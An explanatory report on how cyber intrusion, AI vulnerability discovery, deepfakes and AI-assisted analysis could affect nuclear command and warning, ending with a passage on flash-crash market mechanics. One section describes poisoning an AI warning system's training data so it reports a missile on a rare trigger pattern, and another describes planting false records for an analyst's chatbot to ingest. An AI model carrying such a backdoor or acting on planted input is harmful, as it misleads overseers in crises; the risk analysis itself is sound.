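Sending an order by several routes gives much less protection if the routes can fail together. Suppose, using invented figures, that an order travels by three routes and an intruder has a one in ten chance of blocking each. If the chances are independent, he blocks all three one time in a thousand. Now suppose there is also a one in fifty chance that all three routes share a flawed component and that he has found the flaw. His overall chance of blocking the order rises to about one in fifty, some twenty times higher, almost all of it due to the shared component. This is why Torges includes avoiding a single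 shared vulnerability under containment.

Delaying a launch order can do as much damage as blocking it, depending on the weapon. With enemy warheads on the way, missiles in silos could be destroyed during a ten-minute delay, but the same delay would hardly matter for a submarine hidden at sea. The damage would also depend on whether a president meant to fire on warning or wait until the first explosions, which the United States deliberately keeps ambiguous.

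Safeguards against forged orders can also make genuine orders easier to block. If submarine crews wait for a second source to confirm an order, an intruder who silences that source can hold up a genuine order without touching the original message. Designers probably can't avoid this trade-off entirely.

Specialists, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative's expert, find attempts to disable nuclear forces more plausible than attempts to launch them, though such attempts may not succeed. A government may lose confidence in its forces even if no order has failed. *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that attacks on weapons and their delivery systems threaten the certainty of a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. The World Economic Forum's *Threats to the cybersecurity of nuclear weapons* (2018) adds that a state may not know whether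 anyone has attacked its systems. A government in that position might give launch authority to more officers or plan to fire sooner. Either step would help ensure that weapons can be fired when ordered, but would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

### Losing contact with the missiles

On 23 October 2010, a fault caused the American military to lose contact with 50 of its missiles. It was not an attack, but it is the best-documented case of this kind of failure.

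The launch control centres of F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming once lost contact with fifty nuclear-armed Minuteman III missiles, one ninth of the country's land-based missiles, for about 45 minutes, according to VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong*. Crews saw error messages and warnings that the launch sites were down. At nearly two in the morning, a lieutenant at the base telephoned a support centre to say that he had no idea what was happening.

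The control centres communicate with the missiles in separate time slots. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman as saying that one centre "didn't wait to take its turn". As a result, the Air Force received information it could not verify. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) attributes the failure to communications hardware and reports that officials believed two other missile bases had suffered a similar malfunction about a decade before. Blair later blamed a badly installed circuit card. These accounts are compatible, since a faulty card could well make a computer transmit outside its time slot.

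Security teams with cameras spent several hours checking all 50 silos for break-ins. Officials found no sign of malice and told President Barack Obama about the incident.

Blair says that the underground crews could not have launched those missiles on the president's order. Officials said that an airborne launch centre could have done it instead, and that they had not activated this backup because the country was not on high alert. Both statements can be true, since they concern different ways of launching the missiles. But Blair also says that the crews could not have told whether an enemy was trying to launch the missiles, while officials insisted that an accidental launch was impossible. The public evidence does not settle this disagreement. Blair worked in an underground control centre of this kind in the 1970s, and he also helped to found a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons.

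The outage barely weakened deterrence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* ridicules the idea that an enemy deterred by 1,550 American warheads would attack on learning that there were only 1,500. To undermine deterrence, an attacker would have needed to cause the same failure at all the missile bases, ground the aircraft that serve as a backup and find a way to deal with the submarines.

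The night was alarming because the officers did not know the cause. They could spend hours checking silos because it was peacetime. During a crisis, a faulty card would have looked much like an attack, and the president might have had three to six minutes to decide, by Blair's estimate.

Obama ordered investigators to keep searching for similar weaknesses, and according to Blair they found some. Internet connections at the silos could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. Nobody had noticed this weakness for years, until an unrelated fault made the president curious.

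### Damage that looks like the start of a nuclear attack

An intruder might also damage equipment that conventional and nuclear forces share, an arrangement specialists call entanglement. The main American satellites for protected communications, for example, can carry nuclear orders, but Hays writes that the military has used them mostly for conventional communications.

In a conventional war over an island, one side might disable a satellite that carries both ordinary military messages and nuclear orders, wanting only to stop American ships from coordinating. Officials in Washington would see that they had lost one of their links for nuclear orders, and they have always expected a nuclear attack to begin that way. James Acton, whom Hays cites, named this danger in the title of his 2018 article, "Escalation through Entanglement".

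This would end in nuclear use only if the attacker misjudged how the damage would look, the victim assumed the worst, and neither could correct the mistake in time. Authentication codes and weapon locks would offer no protection, because a president who launched would be giving a genuine order through the proper procedure.

An intruder could make nuclear command fail without damaging anything. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's expert considers espionage by far the biggest cyber risk to nuclear systems. A victim who finds an intruder in a network often cannot tell whether the aim is spying or sabotage, since the same access may serve both. The boundary of the nuclear system is also unclear. Shanahan points to a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors that feed into it or could, and says the boundary is even less clear in some other nuclear states.

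Hays expects the problem to be most acute in a crisis but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Beyza Unal, who has studied nuclear cybersecurity for the think tank Chatham House, told the New Statesman that communications and command are the most vulnerable parts of the nuclear complex, and that she worries most about a leader making a faulty decision based on misinformation. Entanglement seems the most likely way for a computer intrusion to contribute to nuclear use because the intruder has to do so little, but it requires a war or severe crisis already in progress.

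### What AI changes

AI models can already break into some well-defended test networks. For nuclear command, their ability to find previously unknown flaws may matter more. In *Mythos and National Power*, a ChinaTalk interview from April 2026, former White House adviser Ben Buchanan and former Pentagon official Michael Sulmeyer discuss flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found in widely used software, including one that was 27 years old. Millions of automated tests and many experts had missed such flaws. Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, ranks the model close to the best human experts at this work.

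Governments trust old nuclear software partly because it has run for decades without trouble, but the AI model Mythos has weakened the case for assuming that old software is safe. The worry is that a rival with such a model might find a flaw shared by several communication routes and hope to use it to block retaliation, on which deterrence depends.

Mythos found these flaws in open-source code, which anyone can read, whereas someone attacking nuclear command would first have to steal a copy of secret launch software. The attacker would also have to reach networks that their owners try to keep isolated, though Blair's account of the silos suggests that isolation can be less complete than people believe. Physical procedures also help, because a software flaw cannot make two officers turn their keys, but they protect better against an unauthorised launch than against a blocked order.

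Redundant communication routes protect against a blocked launch order, as long as the routes do not share a flaw. An attacker also could not rehearse against the real system or be sure that the defenders had not recently repaired the flaw. If he failed to cut off even one submarine, it could retaliate by destroying his country's cities.

A model like Mythos probably could not give a government the confidence to disarm a nuclear rival. It could more easily make governments doubt their own systems, and that may be dangerous enough in a crisis. Secrecy keeps the code from attackers, but it also makes the doubt hard to remove, because independent researchers cannot check whether the networks are isolated or the routes are separate.

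Hays warns that malware and false signals become a greater danger where old equipment is combined with new digital components. VICE News reports that some nuclear experts question spending billions to replace a relatively safe system with one that may be more vulnerable. An intruder could also get in through suppliers. Blair complains that the United States buys much of its hardware and software for critical networks off the shelf. An AI model could examine a commercial product for flaws without access to a nuclear base, and one flaw might affect every system that uses the product.

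Commercial satellites raise the same problem in orbit. The Pentagon wants to move from a few large satellites, which one general called "big, fat, juicy targets", to many smaller ones, some of them commercial. An enemy would find it harder to destroy them all. But the older nuclear satellites were rigorously certified to perform exactly as intended, and Hays finds that the military is deploying new networks faster than anyone can work out how to certify them. Shabbir (2026), in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, also sees a danger to the satellites themselves, because a company that carries nuclear communications gives an enemy a reason to attack it.

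Defenders can use the same models to search the secret code for flaws, but repairs may take longer than in ordinary software if engineers have to recertify a system after changing it.

Cryptography protects the orders themselves, so reports of weaknesses in it can raise concern about nuclear command. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The announcement gives no grounds for concluding that nuclear systems are affected.

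### Fail-safe reviews

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams called for a new generation of nuclear fail-safe reviews, with every nuclear-armed country carrying out one that specifically considers AI. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how well a country's nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

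She argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as their designers intended, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement stays central to decisions, but that AI may undermine these assumptions. She adds that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

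Governments have so far concentrated on keeping a human in charge of the launch decision. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on this in November 2024, and the head of US Strategic Command promised in 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Williams considers such promises important but insufficient, because AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, which can all shape what a leader believes. Shanahan wrote a year earlier that he saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, but he too expected AI to influence nuclear decisions through the systems around it.

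The events of 2010 support her proposal. Investigators found weaknesses in the Minuteman force once told to look, and a routine review might have found them years earlier. The interval between reviews would now matter more, because a new model can expose flaws that the last reviewers had no means of finding. Rivals are also unlikely to share their results with each other, so a government could learn a lot about its own weaknesses and still have to guess at those of other countries.

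## How false evidence could lead leaders to use nuclear weapons

Codes, locks and the two-person rule do not stop a launch ordered by a president who has been deceived. An attacker who wants nuclear weapons used could therefore falsify the evidence that leaders and their advisers use to judge whether an attack is under way, without tampering with the launch system.

### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is one that a third party deliberately starts between two other states. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst drives a reaction but is unchanged by it. Cold War strategists mostly worried that a small or new nuclear power might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and stay out of it. If an unmarked bomb had destroyed an American port during a quarrel over Berlin, Washington would have suspected Moscow at once, and Moscow, expecting that suspicion, might have considered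 firing first.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, discussed third-party "mischief" together with false alarms and stray weapons. He mainly argued that accidents do not cause wars, because somebody still has to decide to fight. A hoax can trigger that decision, but probably only if the leader sees an enormous advantage in striking first and expects the enemy to see one too. Otherwise the leader could wait for better evidence. The term for a war provoked by a third party appeared two years later in the title of a journal article, Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962).

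*'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) acknowledges that many people thought a third party could not realistically provoke a nuclear war between two states. A terrorist group, for instance, was unlikely to obtain a nuclear weapon. Johnson argues that digital tools make such a provocation easier, because an attacker can forge the signs of an attack instead of carrying one out. A shorter version of his argument, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial intelligence autonomy and the risk of catalytic nuclear war*, includes a "double-sided" attack, in which the attacker strikes both states and each blames the other. In one of its fictional scenarios, hackers working for one state fake a video of a second state's commanders plotting a first strike and leak it into a third state's AI-assisted intelligence system. The third state then attacks.

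Nobody has started a nuclear war with false evidence, so the case for concern rests on an argument with four premises and on real events that resemble parts of this scenario.

1. The forgery reaches the people who decide, or those who advise them.
2. They believe it.
3. They cannot check it before they have to act.
4. They respond with nuclear weapons.

All four must hold, and there is a good objection to each.

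### Getting a forgery in front of a leader

Officers and officials sift warnings and intelligence before they reach a president, which makes it hard for a forgery to get through. Erin Dumbacher's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) describes two ways a deepfake (a convincing fake or altered video, image or recording) could get past them. First, American officials might find one while trying to confirm a warning, because they check social media and foreign news as well as satellite data and foreign leaders' recent statements. Second, a leader might see one on his own phone. Dumbacher notes that President Donald Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes, and that American law lets a president order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone.

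A forgery need not be good to deceive a senior official. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, believed the story and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, as the Modern War Institute recounts. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was false. But Asif responded only with a tweet, in peacetime, and the denial was enough to end the matter.

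False evidence spread during the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, both of which have nuclear weapons. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the fighting lasted four days. A deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets presented it as real. Other people passed off video-game footage as combat. Shortly after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister praised the air force in parliament by quoting a fake front page of a British newspaper.

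Fabricated media reached journalists, millions of ordinary people and at least one minister, but no public evidence shows that it changed a military decision on either side. Both governments had their own radars and pilots, and senior officers of the two armies could telephone each other, which is how they arranged the ceasefire. Much of the fabricated material flattered one side, so people had reason to share it whether or not they believed it. A forger trying to start a nuclear exchange would have needed different material, such as false evidence that one side was preparing its nuclear missiles, and would have had to deceive people with better information than the public had.

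### Why one alarm is not enough

A small calculation shows why American officers want both infrared satellites and radars to report an attack before they trust either.

Suppose a warning system makes ten million checks, and a real attack is under way in 1 of every 10,000. (The true figure is surely far lower.) The sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks when there is no attack. It then detects an attack in 990 of the 1,000 checks made during one, and raises about 10,000 false alarms in the other 9,999,000. Only 990 of roughly 11,000 alarms are real, so a single alarm means about a 9% chance of attack, even though the sensor is right 99.9% of the time when there is no attack.

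If a second sensor is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, both sensors will detect the attack in about 980 of the 1,000 checks made during an attack. Both will give a false alarm in only about ten of the checks made when there is no attack. Two alarms together therefore mean about a 99% chance of attack.

That jump from 9% to 99% holds only if the two alarms are independent. If both rely on the same forged data, the second sounds whenever the first does and adds no information. The chance of a real attack stays near 9%, but an officer who thinks the alarms are independent believes it is 99%. Forging the data behind both alarms could therefore do more damage than making one sensor much less accurate, because the officer's precaution of waiting for a second alarm would make him more confident in a false warning.

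The 9% also depends on how rare attacks are. If an officer in a severe crisis put the chance of attack at 1 in 100 before any alarm, a single alarm would raise it to about 91%. An attacker who waits for a crisis might therefore need to deceive only one sensor.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence and at other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president on board. Within minutes, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. Simulated attack data meant for tests and training had got into the live system.

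A faulty computer chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. The displays showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing and made no sense, and bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again showed no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. Dumbacher credits this judgement alone with averting a possible Soviet counterattack. But even if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm it, so it is hard to know how close the world came to war.

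The American alarms support the objection that people will not believe a false warning, because officers quickly checked independent sensors. They also show that false data can enter a system after the sensors and reach several command posts at once. This happened by accident in 1979, but a saboteur might want to cause it deliberately.

Three false alarms ended well, but that is weak evidence that the next one will. A forged attack would also differ from a random fault, which often looks odd. In 1980 the missile counts made no sense, and the five missiles Petrov saw were strangely few for a first strike. A forger would try to remove such oddities, and Petrov's reasoning is now so well known that any competent forger would know to fake more than five missiles. But each added missile is another that a second sensor ought to detect.

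### AI between the sensor and the officer

Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor false signals so that it reports something that is not there. Armed forces have deceived radars with false echoes for generations. A satellite that detects the heat of missile engines is harder to fool, because the attacker has to imitate a very bright flame in a believable place. Spoofing the radar and the satellite within the same few minutes, with matching tracks, would be harder still.

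If an AI system interprets the readings, an attacker may also be able to corrupt the examples it learns from, which is called data poisoning. A poisoned warning system might do well in every test but report a missile when it detects one rare pattern, which the attacker would produce during a crisis. The attacker would need access to the training data, probably through a supplier or an insider, and the attack could fail if someone retrained the system before the flaw was used.

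A shortage of real examples makes this kind of attack harder to rule out. Nobody has attacked with nuclear weapons since 1945, so Dumbacher expects any AI for detecting a nuclear attack to learn from missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data (examples engineers have made up). Engineers cannot check the synthetic examples against a real nuclear attack. Some of the other data comes from rivals' missile tests, which those rivals can conduct as they choose.

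Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, can mislead people even when nobody has tampered with the warning system. Dumbacher cites research that found people with average familiarity with AI tend to defer to it instead of checking for false alarms, even in matters of national security. An officer who cannot see why a system reports an attack also has little basis for questioning it. The Modern War Institute notes that overconfidence in these systems could also lead operators to miss a real attack.

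Little of this seems to describe today's warning systems. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. It mentions the cybersecurity of nuclear command as one area where work continues. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says that the existing American systems are semi-automated and that people still interpret what they detect. Far less is public about Russia, China and the other nuclear states.

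The US may come to rely more on software to interpret warning and intelligence data. In 2024 the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. A Pentagon office has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

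Agahi sees benefits in such projects. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect that a sensor's readings look like a malfunction. This could be valuable because technical failures caused several past false alarms. In the calculation above, cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise the chance that a given alarm signals a real attack from 9% to about 50%, so officers would waste much less attention on errors. Agahi also warns that a system good at detecting launches may fail to account for the political and military context needed to tell a threat from a test.

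Dumbacher would keep AI out of nuclear early warning. She accepts it for cybersecurity, business processes and simple tasks such as switching on backup power, but thinks that in early warning the risks of invented or spoofed attacks outweigh the benefits.

The disagreement matters most for software that combines several sources. If a program only monitors one radar for faults, the satellite remains an independent check. A program that merges radar and satellite data into a single assessment lets an attacker corrupt both from one place, and an officer who sees only the merged result may mistake it for two separate confirmations. Agahi's argument is strong for software that finds faults, while Dumbacher's is strong for software that merges data, unless officers can still see each sensor's own readings and have practised reading them.

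### A boarding operation and a chatbot

Believing a forgery does little harm if somebody exposes it in time. A case from the war with Iran in spring 2026 shows how such a check can work, and how late it can come. In that case an AI system had made a mistake, and nobody had intended to deceive.

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report had circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives CNN's account in more detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.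 The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.

Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely. They found the error and stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war".

That may be an exaggeration. The account rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. A boarding could also have ended in a diplomatic protest. Three senators have asked for an inspector-general investigation, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish the failures.

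If the account is right, the check worked because people could trace the report to its source and, with the operation at sea, had time to do so. But the analyst did not catch the mistake, and the standard format gave later readers no obvious reason to suspect one. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how the military must verify AI-generated information before acting on it. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI, whose staff might write and enforce such rules, had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

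Someone might have caused the same mistake deliberately by planting false shipping records where an analyst's chatbot would find them. They would then have entered a trusted report without anyone breaking into a classified network. A missile warning would leave much less time to check the evidence.

In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Gavin Wilde (2025) looks to institutional safeguards against deepfakes rather than digital ones such as better detection software. For nuclear decisions, that could mean agreeing in advance who must vouch for a recording before anyone relies on it. Dumbacher wants participants in critical national security calls to consider only verified and unaltered data. She notes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, already labels reports that contain machine-generated content. A similar label on the report about the Chinese ship might have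 prompted the second look sooner.

The quickest check may be to ask the other side. Schelling suggested that after an accident or possible mischief by a third party, Washington and Moscow could at least assure each other that neither was treating it as an attack. They have a hotline for such conversations, but Washington and Beijing do not, according to Dumbacher. A real attacker would also deny attacking, so a denial would be most useful if it came with evidence the other government could verify, such as bombers still parked on their runways.

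### Whether the answer would be nuclear

A leader who believes a forgery may still have good reasons not to use nuclear weapons. If his weapons can survive an attack, he loses little by waiting to see whether the reported missiles are real, and he avoids starting a war by mistake. Schelling thought that secure forces also calm the enemy, because a government that knows its rival can safely wait has less reason to fear a hasty strike. He accepted that aircraft on airborne alert might have more accidents than aircraft on the ground, but argued that airborne alert could still make accidental war less likely.

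This objection is strong for the United States because it has missile submarines at sea. It is weaker for a state whose weapons an enemy might destroy on the ground. The Modern War Institute names North Korea, Pakistan and India as examples of states that may have weaker safeguards or see their survival at stake. Even the United States and Russia are prepared to launch on warning, and an American president who chose to wait would risk losing the country's silo-based missiles.

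Many forgeries, such as a video of generals plotting or a report of smuggled weapons parts, would give a government reason to raise its alert level, stop a ship or bomb a base, but not to launch a nuclear strike. Even these responses could lead to escalation. The other state, which knows it has done nothing, sees an unprovoked act and prepares for more, and the first state takes those preparations as confirmation that the forgery was true. By then the evidence of hostility is real, and exposing the forgery may not stop the escalation.

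Schelling argued that if both sides have gone on extraordinary alert, whoever relaxes first may give the other a good opportunity to attack. He thought they would need a way to stand down together, and perhaps inspectors who could confirm that each was doing so. A forger might therefore leave two governments in a dangerous position that neither wanted, even hours after both had discovered the trick.

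It seems more plausible that a fake would lead to nuclear use by way of a smaller conflict that escalates than by directly triggering a launch. The forgery could be less convincing and would not need perfect timing, but the two states would already have to expect the worst of each other. They would also have more opportunities to stop, as India and Pakistan did in 2025.

### What promises of human control cover

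When the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). China's official summary made the same point. The promise concerns the launch decision itself. Scharre and Depp, who had called for such commitments, consider it a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

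Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese news agency Xinhua said only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They also have not said what counts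 as a major military action.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command. In the United States, the defence act for fiscal year 2025 states as policy that AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. A 2023 bill to bar federal money for launches by autonomous AI did not become law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two wider bills, one on preserving human judgement and accountability in military AI and one on protecting soldiers' own skills. Frudd reports that Congress has not passed them.

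These commitments address the real danger that a machine might launch weapons by itself. They offer much less protection against deception, because the human who keeps control is the person the forger wants to deceive. People were involved at every stage of the 2026 boarding operation. An analyst sent out the false report, officers planned the operation and crews took off. They were stopped because somebody decided to examine the evidence again. Similarly, Petrov was useful in 1983 because he had grounds for doubt that did not come from the satellite. An equally careful officer who saw only forged data and had no time to check other sources would reach the wrong conclusion, even though he was in control.

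Rules about the evidence would help more. A framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 came closer to this than most commitments, barring agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decision as well as carrying it out. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, a decision the three senators criticised in their letter about the boarding case. Even that rule would only have required a human to be involved. It would not have guaranteed that person independent evidence or time to examine it.

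Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that unless it is clear which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. This shortage makes it difficult to design exercises in which officers practise questioning a convincing warning.

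Dumbacher suggests that presidents could be required to confer with congressional leaders before ordering a nuclear first strike, or to give intelligence professionals a set period to validate the information behind a decision. Consultation would do little military harm, since a first strike is not a response to missiles already on their way. A compulsory validation period would be more contentious, because the United States could lose its silo-based missiles while waiting during a real attack. She argues that the United States can accept this risk because enough of its other weapons would survive to retaliate, so it should put accuracy before speed. A country with a small arsenal and no submarines at sea might lose its ability to retaliate during the same delay, so its government would probably refuse.

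## How automated trading turns a shock into a crash

Financial markets are far more open to outsiders than nuclear command. Anyone with an account and enough money can send an order to an exchange, and trading programs at many firms may respond within thousandths of a second. Whether a large order moves the price by a few cents or starts a crash depends mostly on how many others are willing to trade at that moment.

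### Order books and liquidity

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, a list of unmatched buy and sell orders. Buyers can name the highest price they will pay and wait, and sellers can name the lowest price they will accept. A seller in a hurry can instead take the prices that waiting buyers have offered, starting with the highest and working down.

Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same share all day at slightly different prices. A market maker might buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01, earning two cents a share. Computers do nearly all of this work. The firm does not want to hold shares for long, because a sudden fall could cost it the earnings of thousands of trades. Many market makers are free to stop trading when they think the risk is too high.

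Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell at once without moving the price far. Suppose the only buyers are market makers, who together want 1,000 shares at each whole-dollar price from $100 down. If someone has to sell 3,500 shares immediately, she sells 1,000 at $100, 1,000 at $99, 1,000 at $98 and the last 500 at $97, for an average of $98.71 a share.

If the market makers become nervous and withdraw four fifths of their orders, buy orders for only 200 shares remain at each price. The same sale now uses up every order from $100 to $84 and ends at $83, for an average of $91.74 a share. The price has fallen 17% instead of 3%, although the company's value and the size of the sale are unchanged.

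### How selling leads to more selling

A fall to $97 might attract a few bargain hunters and end there. A fall to $83 is more likely to set off automated selling. Some investors leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to, say, $90, to limit their losses. Some programs sell whatever is falling, on the assumption that it will probably fall further. That may be sensible when bad news caused the fall, but the programs may also sell when the only cause is a thin order book.

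Market makers add to the problem because they have bought shares all the way down and now own more than they want. Firms limit how much their programs may hold, and a program that reaches its limit has to sell or stop buying. Either response leaves fewer buyers for everybody else.

Investors who have borrowed to buy shares may be forced to sell. Suppose an investor holds 1,000 of these shares at $100, bought with $25,000 of her own money and $75,000 of debt, and her lender requires her stake to stay above 20% of the shares' value. At $97 her stake is $22,000, about 23%, and she does not have to sell. At $83 it is $8,000, less than 10%, and she must sell about 518 shares to get back to 20%. If nobody has added new orders to the thinned book, her sale alone pushes the price to $80, which may be low enough to force the next borrower to sell.

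The fall also spreads to related assets. The E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago, follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares in the index, traders called arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell the shares, which normally brings the two prices back together. When the E-mini is falling for no good reason, the same trades pull the shares down too. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found in *The Flash Crash* that in May 2010, orders on the Nasdaq exchange for a large fund that tracks the index began to shift 7 to 8 milliseconds after a price change in Chicago.

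### The crash of 6 May 2010

Flash crashes mostly reverse within minutes or hours. The best-studied one happened in the United States on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The standard account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Share prices had been falling all day on bad news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company, which press and academic accounts later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, described the sale as genuine hedging, meaning protection against losses on investments the seller already held.

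The company left the selling to a program whose target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This rule turned out to be dangerous because volume can rise without new buyers. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, the target would be about 900. If they then panicked and passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 20,000, the target would be 1,800. The sale took about 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours over a sale of this size, according to the joint report.

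High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the contracts at first. From about 2:41 they were also selling, largely to one another. The CFTC and SEC staff found that in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster, but absorbed little of what the program sold.

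At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard in Chicago stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The contract had lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. It began to rise almost as soon as trading resumed, and by 2:55 it had returned to its pre-crash level, according to Aldrich and colleagues.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was already down about 3.9% at 2:42. It then lost another 573 points in five minutes, reaching its low at 2:47, 9.16% below the previous day's close (Schapiro, 2010). Descriptions of a thousand-point crash include the losses from earlier in the day. At its lowest, the S&P 500 was 8.58% below its previous close, while a fund that is supposed to track it was down 10.12% (SEC and CFTC, 2010).

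Some individual shares did much worse than the E-mini, several minutes later. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Somebody paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple. Market makers had withdrawn their real orders, leaving only placeholder orders at prices they had never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices.

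Researchers still disagree about parts of this sequence. In another paper, *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) classified more than 15,000 trading accounts and concluded that high-frequency traders had probably made the fall worse. In the later version, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues emphasise that these traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. The two findings are compatible, because a program that always sells its holdings quickly does little harm when buyers are plentiful but can be destructive when they are scarce.

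It is also unclear how much the five-second pause helped. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the index-tracking fund arrived later and later as the crash developed. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling the reports as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not tell which prices were current, and returned when they could. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, since the delays may only have been a result of very heavy trading.

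### Navinder Sarao's false orders

Five years after the crash, American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from west London, of contributing to it. He practised spoofing, which meant placing sell orders that he intended to cancel. His program kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini order book, a few price steps above the market price, and moved them whenever the price moved so that hardly anyone could fill them.

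Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes what he admitted about the day of the crash. His program ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth from $170 million to $200 million or more and made up 20% to 29% of everything on offer in the order book. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall.

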